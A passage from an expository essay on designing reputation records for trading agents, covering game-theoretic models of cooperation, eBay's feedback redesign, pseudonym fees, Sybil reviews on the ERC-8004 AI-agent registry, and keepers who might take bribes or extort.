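and that the share of cooperators can then reach β/(1 + β). With α = 1.5 and β = 4, the share can be as high as 80%. If α is 2 or more, the condition never holds, because the right-hand side is always below 1. Allowing honest moves to remove marks does not raise the maximum.

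Agents must not be able to remove marks from their own records. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, find that strict equilibria with cooperation are impossible if players can erase their own records. This is an argument for having someone other than the agents keep the record.

### What more context buys

A keeper can store more than a count. The table compares three kinds of record under Clark and colleagues' conditions. Each entry gives the largest share of agents that can cooperate as lives become long and errors become rare. The count column assumes the strategy with a tolerance of K marks. The other two columns allow any strict equilibrium in which matched partners never settle on an outcome when both would prefer another available one.

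| Payoffs | Count of own bad marks | Full history of own actions | Own actions and partners' actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5, β = 4 | 80% | nearly all | nearly all |
| α = 1.5, β = 0.8 | none | nearly all | nearly all |
| α = 2, β = 1 | none | none | nearly all |
| α = 3, β = 4 | none | none | nearly all |
| α = 3, β = 8 | none | nearly all | nearly all |

A full history of an agent's own actions is enough to support cooperation if α is below 2 and α − 1 is less than β, or if β is greater than α(α − 1). When α is 2 or more, the strategy has newcomers start by cheating everyone. After a certain number of marks, they become honest with partners they expect to be honest. After more marks, they are honest with everybody, including known cheats, because one further mark would exclude them for good. These "supercooperators" lose β whenever they meet a cheat, but they collect marks slowly,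 which keeps the number of excluded agents down. The construction proves that cooperation is possible under these conditions, but marketplaces are unlikely to use it because they would have to tell new members to start by cheating.

Recording the partner's action as well removes the restriction on payoffs. The keeper gives an agent a bad mark for cheating an honest partner, but not when both sides cheated. An agent in good standing that meets a known cheat expects to be cheated, so it cheats too and keeps its good standing. The keeper does not need to store the partner's standing, because the partner's action reveals it.

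This depends on both sides choosing before they see what the other has done. Clark and colleagues find that if one agent can act before its partner, first-order and second-order records support no better outcome than a one-off deal would. An interdependent record still works, so a keeper in a market where buyers pay first and sellers deliver later has good reason to store each partner's standing at the time of the deal.

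Letting agents decline deals is often easier than collecting more context. Suppose either side can decline, and both then get less than they would from honest trade. Nobody is tempted to decline an honest partner, so the keeper can ignore declined deals and count only cheating. Clark and colleagues show that a first-order record then supports cooperation even where it could not without that option. The option does not help in the donor's game, where refusing to help is the more profitable choice. A marketplace where both sides gain from a sale can therefore keep simpler records than a network whose members ask each other for favours.

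### How long a bad mark should last

A mark deters cheating only if an agent loses more from the resulting exclusion than it gains by cheating. An agent excluded for M periods loses trade worth δ + δ² + ... + δᴹ. With α = 2 and δ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 for one period, slightly less than the gain of 1 from cheating, and 1.71 for two periods. Twenty periods would raise the loss to 7.9 but would also harm honest agents much more. If each agent in good standing has a 2% chance per period of getting a false mark, about 4% of agents are excluded at any time when marks last two periods, and about 29% when they last twenty.

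Temporary exclusion also requires partners to enforce it. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, study a market in which a lender decides whether to make a loan and the borrower then decides whether to repay. Suppose that lenders are supposed to exclude defaulters for five periods, and that the record shows exactly when each default happened. A borrower in the fifth period will soon have a clean record, and so has a strong reason to repay. Lending to that borrower is profitable, so lenders do it, and exclusion lasts only four periods. The same argument then applies to the fourth period, and so on until no exclusion remains. Defaulting then has no penalty, so lenders stop making loans.

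The solution is to show lenders less information. If the record shows only whether a borrower defaulted in the last five periods, lenders cannot tell borrowers whose exclusion is nearly over from recent defaulters, who have most of their exclusion still to come and so lose little by defaulting again. *The Design of Credit Information Systems* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2017) adds that making some loans to defaulters can improve efficiency, because it raises the proportion of likely re-offenders among borrowers with a default on record and so makes lenders more wary of the whole group.

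In these models, every agent would cheat if it benefited from doing so. Records have another use when some sellers are better than others. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2018) models a market where each seller's quality changes at random over time and buyers leave feedback. If average quality is low, unlimited records always cause the market to break down in the long run. Deleting old records encourages buyers to experiment with sellers again, which can keep trade going. Welfare is highest when positive records are kept for a short time and negative ones for a long but limited time. The model seems to fit software agents well, since an agent's code can change while its name stays the same.

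Erasing records can encourage cheating, however. Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, consider agents that deal with one partner when young and another when old. A young agent that cheats a cooperating partner gets a mark that only its next partner sees. Cheating becomes more attractive if the keeper might clear the mark before that meeting, and every self-interested agent cheats if the keeper always clears it.

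A keeper should therefore decide how long a mark lasts based on how strong the temptation to defect is and how often marks are false. It should show that an agent has a mark, but not the mark's date. If agents change over time, it should let bad marks expire too, but later than good ones.

### One verdict or many opinions

Under image scoring, it makes no difference whether agents share their opinions of one another, because a donor's new reputation doesn't depend on the recipient's. Rules that do depend on the recipient's reputation work only if agents mostly agree on what it is.

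Stern judging can work very badly when agents disagree about who is good. Suppose every agent watches others and forms its own opinions. If B thinks A is bad and refuses to help, an observer who thinks A is good will consider B bad. If B helps A, observers who think A is bad will consider B bad instead. Once opinions are independent and half of them are favourable, any action a donor takes will match an observer's view of the recipient half the time. Half the population then considers any given agent good, even one that never helps anybody.

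Morsky and colleagues prove that reputations under this rule always converge to a single long-run level, however favourable the population's initial opinions are. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, show that defectors then take over and the average payoff falls to zero. This happens because discriminators help half the time, at a loss to themselves, while defectors receive just as much help and give none.

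Now suppose that a single judge watches one action by each agent every round, applies stern judging, and announces the verdict to everyone. The judge errs with probability u. A discriminator always does what the public record requires, so it is good with probability 1 − u. A defector can be good in two ways: it refuses a bad recipient and the judge is right, or it refuses a good recipient and the judge is wrong. Each has probability u(1 − u), which makes 2u(1 − u) in total. Discriminators earn (b − c)(1 − u) per round and a rare defector earns 2bu(1 − u), so defectors cannot invade if

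b/c > 1 + 2u/(1 − 2u).

If the judge is wrong 5% of the time (u = 0.05), the benefit of help must be about 1.11 times its cost. The required ratio rises to 1.67 at an error rate of 20% and to 5 at 40%. At u = 0.5 the verdicts are random, and no ratio is high enough. Cooperation can therefore survive a judge who is wrong fairly often if help is valuable enough, whereas no benefit is large enough to sustain it under stern judging with private opinions.

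Adding judges helps if they still announce one verdict. Kessinger and Plotkin's model allows an institution to have several members and require a minimum number of favourable votes. Under their rules, three judges who each err 5% of the time and decide by majority would lower the required ratio from 1.11 to about 1.01. If the judges instead published separate opinions and each agent chose one, some of the original disagreement would return.

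### Agreement without a central judge

Agents can also reach agreement by talking. Kessinger and Plotkin cite work showing that gossip can produce enough agreement to sustain cooperation if it spreads quickly, though it takes time. They also mention perspective-taking, in which an observer judges the donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient. If donor B refuses to help recipient A because B thinks A is bad, the observer accepts the refusal even if the observer thinks better of A. Perspective-taking can be mentally demanding, and it gives cheats an easy excuse because they can always say they distrusted the recipient.

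A population can also let one agent observe each deal and have everyone adopt that agent's view. This produces the same agreement as a central judge would, without requiring a permanent institution, but everyone must hear and believe a different observer each time. Mun, Le and Baek (2024), in *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, suggest that such one-way communication may have been realistic when small parties of travellers brought the news.

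An alternative is to average agents' opinions. Opinions and levels of help both range from 0 to 1, and agents repeatedly replace their opinion of somebody with a weighted average of everyone's opinions of them. If all agents have equal influence overall, they end up agreeing on the average of their original views.

Agreement of this kind does not sustain cooperation under every rule. Mun and colleagues find that only four of the leading eight keep full cooperation stable when assessments contain errors. Under all four, a good agent that helps a bad one remains good. The four include simple standing but not stern judging, under which reputations settle at one half even though everybody agrees. This model is hard to compare directly with Kessinger and Plotkin's because it uses a sliding scale, while their verdicts are either good or bad. Still, it suggests that a platform that averages its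 users' ratings would be safer with simple standing, and that stern judging is better suited to a keeper who gives a definite verdict. Another weakness of averaging is that agents with slightly different assessment rules can drift into the population unopposed.

Compared with these methods, a central keeper produces agreement quickly and without agents having to talk to each other. But the agents also share the keeper's mistakes, so an agent it misjudges loses all its partners until the next assessment. If only one neighbour had misjudged that agent, it could still deal with the others.

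### Judging conduct in groups

All the rules so far concern an agent facing one partner. Many joint projects have several members, some in good standing and some not, and the keeper has to decide what counts as good conduct in such a group. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a game in which three agents each choose whether to pay 1 into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by R and divides it equally among all three agents, whether or not they paid. With R = 2, an agent that pays gets back only two thirds of its own payment, so each agent would rather let the others pay.

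A rule for this game must assess an agent for each combination of its own standing, its partners' standings and its action. There are twelve combinations, and therefore 4,096 possible rules. Wei and colleagues looked for pairs of rules and strategies that keep out every alternative strategy. With R = 2 and each type of error at 2%, they found 656 pairs that sustain some cooperation. Of these, 128 achieve more than 91% of the highest possible payoff, and only these 128 remain when R falls to 1.1.

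These 128 rules share a simple principle, which Wei and colleagues phrase as "all good, help; one bad, halt". An agent should contribute when all its partners are good, and loses its reputation if it doesn't. An agent in good standing should not contribute when exactly one partner is bad, and keeps its reputation if it doesn't. The rules can differ on what to do when several partners are bad, because this seldom happens once a population cooperates. With only one partner, the principle is the same as in the leading eight.

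The pool leaves no way to exclude one member alone, and anyone who contributes also benefits the cheat, so there is reason to stop a whole project because of one member, even if that may seem harsh. Clark and colleagues found much the same strategy for groups with simple records, where agents contribute only if all their current partners have good records. It works in their model when cheating gains an agent sufficiently more against cheats than against honest partners.

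The principle's drawbacks increase with group size. If 5% of agents are bad, an agent finds all its partners good about 90% of the time in a group of three, but only 63% of the time in a group of ten. Wei and colleagues confirmed the principle for groups of three and four, so its performance in large groups is uncertain. A keeper that can remove a bad member before the project starts would avoid these drawbacks.

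Their results also indicate that a keeper should work hardest to prevent false bad marks. Reducing the rate of these errors moves many pairs of rules and strategies into the highest tier of cooperation, while reducing false good marks only adds pairs that sustain a low level of cooperation.

A group can get stuck with almost everyone in bad standing, a danger that does not arise between two partners. This can happen under 12 of the 128 successful pairs of rules. These 12 make it hard for bad agents to recover when few good ones are left, so a run of errors that takes the population past a tipping point can end cooperation permanently. Under the other 116, good reputations recover from any starting point.

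## Getting true reports and stable identities

The rules for updating a record depend on somebody reporting what happened and on each agent keeping one name. A designer has to arrange for both, because victims may not report, agents may hide victims' reports or abandon the names those reports are attached to, and people who were never customers may submit reports.

### Victims who stay silent

Cheated traders complained to the law merchant because the award at least covered the cost of an appeal. Most online markets don't pay for reviews, and reviewers may face retaliation. Until 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and the site published each rating immediately. A seller could therefore wait for the buyer's rating and give the same rating in return.

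Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. Around 70% of traders left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of deals, but both did so in 64%. When both ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who answered a negative rating with another took a median of 0.77 days, compared with 2.98 days when the buyer's rating had been positive.

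Retaliation accounted for less than 1.2% of mutual ratings, but the threat of it kept many other buyers from complaining. About 65% of traders both bought and sold, and eBay combined their ratings from both roles into one score, so a bad rating as a buyer could hurt someone's later sales. Two thirds of rated users had a perfect record, yet Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in 21% of deals.

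Letting each side respond to the other also helped get good deals onto the record, because sellers often rated satisfied buyers first and asked for a rating in return. A redesign therefore had to stop retaliation without losing these reports. Bolton and colleagues tested two candidate designs in a laboratory with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, a seller auctioned an item to three potential buyers, took the winner's money and then chose the item's quality, from 0 to 100%. Higher quality cost the seller more, and posting a rating cost a small fee. Buyers could not cheat, so any negative rating from a seller was retaliation.

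One group used eBay's old rules. A second used blind ratings, which each side submitted without seeing the other's. A third kept the old rules but added a five-point quality rating, which only buyers could give and sellers saw only as an average.

| | Old rules | Blind ratings | Added buyer-only rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
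| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Efficiency compared with old rules | | 16% higher | 27% higher |

Under the old rules, traders realized only 47% of the possible value. Both redesigns improved on this, though only the 27% gain was statistically significant. Blind ratings were just as informative, but fewer people left them.

eBay chose the buyer-only rating and introduced it in spring 2007. Buyers could now also score the item description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges, and the site showed only averages, after at least ten ratings. Sellers retaliated against 46.8% of negative ratings under the conventional system. When a buyer gave a positive conventional rating but the lowest detailed scores, they retaliated in 0.4% of cases. Some buyers used the new scores as a hiding place: about 15% of those who gave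 the lowest detailed scores still left a positive conventional rating.

In May 2008 eBay went further and barred sellers from giving buyers negative feedback. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that quality rose across the marketplace. They attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to weak sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to sellers improving their service. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market transparency, adverse selection, and moral hazard*, also found that buyers became more satisfied once ratings were less biased, but found no increase in sellers leaving. In their account, sellers who could either leave or improve chose to improve. The studies differ on how the market got better, but both support the view that fear of retaliation had kept it from improving.

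One-sided ratings suit a market like eBay, where the buyer pays first and the seller has most of the opportunities to cheat. But they protect sellers less from bad buyers, and Bolton and colleagues heard of some buyers who blackmailed sellers by threatening bad ratings. Blind ratings seem better where both sides can cheat, but they need a deadline, and a seller who expects a bad review can delay its publication until then by not submitting a rating. MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, kept ratings hidden for 21 days. A program that made one deal a minute could cheat about 30,000 more clients in that time, so a record keeper for software agents would need a much shorter deadline.

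### Records that agents can edit

A victim who does complain may later agree to withdraw the complaint. eBay removed a rating if both sides consented. This gave sellers another reason to retaliate, because a buyer who had also received a bad rating was more likely to consent. Restaurants sometimes pay customers to remove bad reviews from Yelp.

*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) models a market where agents can routinely erase records of their own actions. Each period, an agent meets a new partner, and their deal produces a signal of what the agent did. The agent then discloses the signal or erases it, at little or no cost. Later partners see the disclosed signals but not how many deals the agent has made, so they can't tell whether any signals were erased.

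An agent that can erase signals can always keep its current record, so its prospects never get worse, and it will be honest only if honesty improves them. The possible improvement is limited, and each honest deal must improve its prospects enough to make up for the forgone gain from cheating. With α = 2, β = 1, and a weight of 0.9 on the next period's payoff, Pei's proof implies that an agent will deal honestly at most about 27 times, however long it lives. That is less than 3% of 1,000 deals, or about 0.3% of 10,000.

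Very short-lived agents don't cooperate either, because they have too little future to protect. Agents with lifespans in between can sustain some cooperation if α − 1 is greater than β, meaning that cheating gains an agent more against an honest partner than against a cheat. Pei's construction divides agents into juniors, who have never disclosed an honest deal, and seniors, who have disclosed at least one. Juniors are honest with seniors and sometimes with each other, while seniors cheat everybody. A junior accepts a loss now in order to become a senior and exploit later juniors. If agents live too long, seniors make up most of the population, and becoming one is no longer worth the initial loss.

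If α − 1 is no greater than β, as in the running example, no cooperation survives under a first-order record when agents can erase signals. This result covers equilibria that still hold when each agent's payoffs vary slightly in ways that others cannot see. Clark and colleagues found that first-order records would support cooperation in these same cases if signals could not be erased.

Pei's argument depends on an agent's record looking the same after an erased deal as before it. A keeper that sees every deal, perhaps because payments pass through it, could publish the number of deals beside the number of reviews. A restaurant with 900 visits and 12 reviews would look different from one with 15 visits and 12 reviews. This remedy is imperfect because many satisfied customers never write reviews, and it requires traders to let the keeper see all their business. A simpler rule would allow a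 report to be withdrawn only if the keeper finds it false, but somebody has to pay for that judgment.

### Coming back under a new name

An agent that cannot erase a bad mark may still be able to abandon its whole record. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study this kind of whitewashing with the payoffs of the running example. The keeper publishes everything done under each name. In every period, a share x of traders (α in the paper) leaves for good and newcomers replace them. Any trader can take a new name for free, and nobody can tell such a trader from a real newcomer.

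One way to deter whitewashing is for everyone to cheat forever after a single offence, but one mistyped key would then ruin the market.

A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. A newcomer is honest with established traders, who cheat the newcomer with probability q. A trader who cheats and changes names gains 1 today and has to pay the dues tomorrow. With probability 1 − x the trader is still in the market. With the same probability the next partner is established, and being cheated by that partner costs 2 compared with an honest deal. Otherwise the partner is another newcomer, and the trader misses the chance to collect dues, worth 1. In a large market with few mistakes, the dues are just high enough if

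q(1 − x)(2 − x) = 1.

If a tenth of traders leave each period, q is about 0.58. The average payoff per period is 1 − x/(2 − x), so the market loses about 5% of the gains from full honesty. If a hundredth leave, it loses 0.5%.

In a large market, some trader will nearly always have cheated or made a mistake in the previous period, so the kinder rule of distrusting newcomers only after such a period would still put them under suspicion nearly all the time. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better than charging dues. The burden on honest newcomers therefore comes from free names, and a cleverer rule for reading the record will not remove it.

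A keeper can instead charge a fee, F, for each new name. Suppose that traders shun any name that has cheated. With α = 2, cheating once gains 1, but the cheat must pay F next period to keep trading. With x = 0.1, the cheat has a 0.9 chance of still being in the market, so the fee deters cheating if 0.9F is at least 1, or F is at least 1.11. An honest trader can afford this because they expect ten deals worth 1 each. If α is 7, as in one of the law merchant examples, the fee must be at least 6.7, and at α = 10 it must be at least 10, which is all that an honest trader expects to earn.

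The fee works less well when traders differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick imagine rich traders who value each unit of money a hundredth as much as poor traders do. To deter the rich, the fee would have to be at least 111, but the poor will pay at most 10. A fee of 10 would take away nearly all the benefit for the poor while costing the rich the equivalent of 0.1, a tenth of what they gain by cheating once.

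Markets for software agents have the same problem when deals vary in size. An agent that earns a cent per job needs 500 jobs to recover a five-dollar fee, while one that steals fifty dollars from a single client still gains forty-five. The keeper could instead require a deposit, which costs honest agents less because they get it back when they leave, and which can be larger for larger deals. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees because deposits need a central authority to decide who has cheated. A record keeper may already decide this, but if it holds deposits, it could also wrongly seize them.

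One solution is to give each person a pseudonym that they can obtain only once in a given market. A trusted intermediary checks the person's real identity and certifies the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. This works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Traders may still use names they can replace, but others will distrust them, so honest traders choose the certified pseudonym. Newcomers then no longer have to accept worse treatment until they build a reputation.

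The scheme depends on people not lending their identities to others, and someone must decide how much of a person's activity one pseudonym covers. A broad scope makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also lets others connect activities the person would like to keep apart. For software agents, the certificate would have to go to the owner, because an owner can make as many copies of a program as they will pay for.

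### Fabricated praise on ERC-8004

Whitewashers use several names one after another, while an owner of Sybil identities uses many at once, often to praise the same agent. The largest test so far of an open record for AI agents is *ERC-8004*, a standard for registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. According to Singh (2026), authors from the software company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Programs on the blockchain keep the records in a common place, but nobody there hears disputes or checks whether reports are true.

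The standard defines three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a transferable token, with a link to a file that describes its services.
- The Reputation Registry stores clients' feedback, which consists of a number and up to two free-form labels such as "uptime". Clients can revoke feedback but not delete it.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by somebody who runs the job again.

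Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and feedback event on three blockchains from launch until 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, transaction costs and related payments. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
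| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
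| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all the feedback, an average of 387 records each. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. Reviewers might have been real customers who had not attached proof, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer that agents use with x402, a common payment protocol.

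The registry prevents an agent's owner or operator from rating it, but only by checking the address that sends the review. An owner can get around this by putting a little money into a new wallet and sending the review from there. Xiong and colleagues traced which address had first funded each reviewer and flagged reviewers with a common source. A shared source does not prove coordination, since a service may fund wallets for unrelated users. But in the largest groups, reviewers also went through long lists of agents giving the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

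Among agents that also had other feedback, flagged reviews had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The bigger problem is that most rated agents on two of the three blockchains have only flagged reviews, so clients have no reliable feedback about them.

Even genuine reviews are hard to combine. Reviewers use the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, and the registry's built-in summary takes a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but people could still raise an average by adding perfect scores. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach 90, at a cost of about one cent on Base,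 and the median agent needs only one.

Xiong and colleagues compare these costs with the payments that agents receive. Among agents on Base whose payments they could identify, the median had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a fake review. Payments received are only a rough measure of what an attacker could steal, but the gap is so large that a more exact figure would hardly change the conclusion.

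The standard's designers expected users to choose which reviewers to count, rather than treat the plain average as a trust score. They also expected others to build services that rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. They recommend fixed scales, medians in place of averages, a cap on the influence of each reviewer or funder, and proof of a payment or task behind each review.

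Requiring proof of payment gives limited protection against fake reviews, because Sybils can buy from their own owner. The owner gets the money back, so a fake review costs only the transaction fee. If the keeper took 5% of each sale, a fake one-dollar purchase would cost the owner at least five cents, but honest traders would pay the 5% too. Weighting reviews by the amount spent makes influence more expensive but gives small customers less say.

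### Limiting what Sybils can steal

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money honest agents can lose to dishonest ones, rather than trying to work out which reviews are fake. Each agent trusts certain others up to a fixed amount, and a client can pay a provider only if a chain of trust with enough unused capacity connects them.

Suppose honest agents have two links to an attacker's group, each worth $10. The attacker can create 10,000 identities that all vouch for one another, but every payment from an honest client has to cross one of those two links, so at most $20 is at risk. Each payment reserves capacity along its route. A positive or neutral rating from the client frees that capacity, and a negative rating uses it up permanently.

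This lets malicious buyers destroy trust between honest agents by paying for services and then complaining. To do so, they must first gain trust by paying honest providers and rating them positively. Zhang and colleagues also limit the length of each route. With a limit of four links, every dollar paid to honest agents can destroy at most three dollars of trust between them. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybils on a network built from Ethereum transactions and artificial payments, losses stayed within the predicted limits.

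The limit on losses holds only if the system starts from a set of honest agents, called TrustRoots, that give out the first links. Somebody has to choose them, so the design still relies on a trusted party. A new provider pays a fee for its first link, much as in Friedman and Resnick's market. Honest clients must also submit their feedback before a deadline. Authorizing a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is too much for the many agent payments below one cent. A provider can also earn trust through good work and then steal up to the limit, so clients still need a record of whom to avoid.

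### When it is still the same agent

More than 550,000 AI agents had registered on blockchain markets by October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues, but it is unclear what a registration identifies. Under ERC-8004, it identifies an entry in a list. The owner can change the linked file at any time, run different software behind it or sell the token. In an online discussion of *ERC-8004*, one commenter asked, "Is there any way to ensure consistent behavior from Agents?" Another proposed adding decentralized identifiers, a web standard for names that their holders control, and checking that no two entries use the same one. This would prevent two agents from claiming the same name, but an owner could still obtain many names. Xiong and colleagues also point out that these identifiers establish who an agent is, not how it behaves.

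The definition of "the same agent" should depend on how clients use the record. A record meant to deter cheating has to follow whoever profits from the cheating, usually the owner, while one meant to predict the quality of the next job has to follow the software. A record keeper can serve both purposes by storing the owner and the software version, but most registries attach everything to a single name.

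If one owner runs a hundred copies of a program under separate names, a bad mark on one should count against all of them, or the owner effectively has a hundred chances to cheat. When the copies belong to a hundred different owners, all the copies share the program's faults, but one owner's fraud is little reason to suspect the rest. ERC-8004 lets an agent list its registrations on other blockchains, but nobody verifies the list, and Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the same agent's scores on different blockchains.

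An update to the underlying model leaves the owner the same but may change the agent's abilities completely. Marks for cheating should therefore survive an update, or owners could whitewash their records by releasing new versions. Ratings of quality should count for less after an update, but they should not lapse altogether, because an owner with a good record would then have reason to delay improvements or make them secretly. A keeper usually cannot see which program is running. Secure hardware can certify this, and the Validation Registry would accept such certificates, but the registry was not yet in use when Xiong and colleagues collected their data.

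A change of owner is harder because a good name is worth money. Friedman and Resnick cite two models by the economist Steven Tadelis on the sale of names. In one, a trader who plans to leave the market has a reason to stay honest to the end, because a good name will sell for more. In the other, skilled traders may sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes reputations less informative but not useless. A buyer may also want the name for a single fraud. For example, an agent could earn a thousand good reviews by doing ten dollars' worth of one-cent jobs, and its next owner could use them to win a contract worth far more.

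When an ERC-8004 token is transferred, the registry clears the agent's payment address but keeps the feedback attached to the agent's ID number. Clearing the feedback too would punish some honest users, because not every transfer is a sale. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. A keeper could instead show when the token last changed hands and which feedback came after that, so that clients could recognise a recently sold name without treating every transferred agent as a newcomer.

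## Keeping the record keeper from bribery and extortion

Fines, marks and certified names are useless if the record keeper sells false reports. Even a keeper with no stake in the trades it records has its own payoff, from fees, a salary or bribes. It may extort money from an honest agent by threatening to give it a false bad report. It may also double-cross a client by selling the client's partner a false good report, which lets the partner cheat the client. Double-crossing is much harder to prevent than extortion because its victims know only that a partner cheated them, whereas victims of extortion know that the keeper is corrupt.

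### Extortion by the law merchant

Milgrom and colleagues extended their game to let the judge, or law merchant, demand bribes. In this version, the judge earns a small profit on each query and, before the traders query, may demand a bribe from one who has no unpaid judgments. If that trader refuses and queries anyway, the judge must falsely report an unpaid judgment. Milgrom and colleagues required this to make the case hard, because if the judge were free to drop the threat, there would be an equilibrium in which traders ignore it and the judge never carries it out.

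In this equilibrium, a trader who has never paid a bribe refuses any demand and makes no query that period. The trader misses one deal but returns in good standing. A trader who has paid before will pay any demand up to α − Q, the most that one deal can yield after the query fee. The judge demands that amount from anyone who has paid before and nothing from anyone else.

A trader who pays once therefore expects the judge to take everything from then on. Good standing is worth nothing to such a trader, who may as well cheat the current partner and ignore the fine. Paying a bribe of B yields α − Q − B now and nothing later, while refusing yields nothing now and 1 − Q in every later period. Traders must prefer to refuse even a tiny bribe, so the condition is α − Q ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently

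α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ).

The conditions for trade under an honest judge must also hold. With α = 2, Q = 0.5 and low enough appeal costs, they require a δ of at least 2/3. If the judge might extort, δ must be at least 3/4. The number of periods that a trader cares about, roughly 1/(1 − δ), must rise from three to four, because a trader who refuses to pay a bribe gives up one period's trade. The increase is one period for any α and Q, provided the temptation to cheat is what limits trade, so it matters little where traders already need a lot of patience. In the published example with α = 7, the lowest workable δ rises only from 0.90 to 0.91.

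If the judge makes a demand that the trader will refuse, the judge gains nothing and loses the profit on a query. Any profit is enough to make the judge prefer honesty, however impatient the judge is. Victims also don't need to warn other traders, which matters because traders in this game know only their own dealings.

This protection depends on traders expecting that one payment would lead to further demands. If they believed that one payment would settle the matter, they would pay up to 1 − Q to avoid missing a deal, and the judge would have reason to demand payment. Milgrom and colleagues show that an equilibrium without extortion exists, but they do not rule out other equilibria.

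They also leave open what they consider the hardest case, in which a trader with an unpaid judgment bribes the judge to hide it. The trader can then cheat the next partner, ignore the new judgment as well, and gain α − Q, part of which can go to the judge. With α = 2 and Q = 0.5, the two have 1.5 to share each time. Honest traders could protect themselves from extortion by refusing to pay, but here the trader and the judge both want the bribe, and the partner it harms is not present.

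### A keeper that sells information

Dixit studies this problem for a record keeper that operates for profit. His example comes from Diego Gambetta's study of the Sicilian mafia. A cattle breeder told Gambetta that he and the butcher each expected the other to cheat, so both paid a man called Peppe to make the deal possible. Peppe took a 2% commission for information, and more when he also guaranteed quality and payment.

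In Dixit's model, traders pay the keeper a fee, F, at the start of each period. Once they know their partners, the keeper tells each client whether it knows of any past cheating by that partner. It learns of cheating only when the victim is a client. It could pay to find out about other cases but chooses not to, because if it recorded offences against everyone, traders would behave honestly towards non-clients too, and nobody would need to pay the fee. Ignoring those offences also saves the keeper money. The keeper even tells its honest clients to cheat non-clients, which raises the fee it can charge.

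Dixit finds that, without a record keeper, some communities could settle into either general honesty or general cheating. Someone hoping to sell information there could profit by sowing distrust. A little public news about cheats helps the keeper, though, because clients then have more to lose by cheating and the keeper can charge them more. If public information is too good, traders behave honestly without paying anyone.

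The keeper can't charge clients everything that honest trade is worth to them. A client left with no surplus would pay the fee once, cheat a partner, and lose nothing by giving up the service. Dixit (2007), in *Economic Governance 2*, gives a simplified version of the model in which the limit is easy to calculate. In the payoffs used here, honest trade leaves a client with 1 − F per period. Cheating gains the client α − 1 today and costs that surplus in every later period. Clients therefore stay honest only if

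F ≤ 1 − (α − 1)(1 − δ)/δ.

With α = 2 and δ = 0.9, the keeper can charge a fee of at most about 0.89. If running the service costs 0.95 per client, the keeper cannot cover its costs, even though honest trade is worth 1 to each client. Some useful keepers will therefore never operate.

The limit is lower if the keeper may disappear, because its records would go too and a cheat could start afresh. By the formula in the fuller model, a 10% chance per period that the keeper disappears would lower the highest fee from 0.89 to about 0.77. If each act of cheating also had a 10% chance of becoming public knowledge, the highest fee would be about 0.83.

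Dixit's keeper can extort money by waiting until a client has paid and then demanding a second payment to keep the client's record clean. The client's remedy is to pay no more fees to that keeper. The keeper therefore compares one extra fee now with the profit it would have made from this client later. Let D be the discount factor multiplied by the chances that the keeper and the client both survive to the next period, and let I be the keeper's cost of serving one client. The keeper does not extort if

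F ≤ (F − I)D/(1 − D).

D must be at least 0.5 if the service costs almost nothing to run, 0.67 if costs take half the fee, and 0.83 if they take 80% of it. The keeper's patience and profit margin now matter, unlike in the law merchant game. Traders who expect to leave the market soon have more reason to fear extortion, because the keeper has less future business with them to lose.

### Why an honest keeper must be expensive

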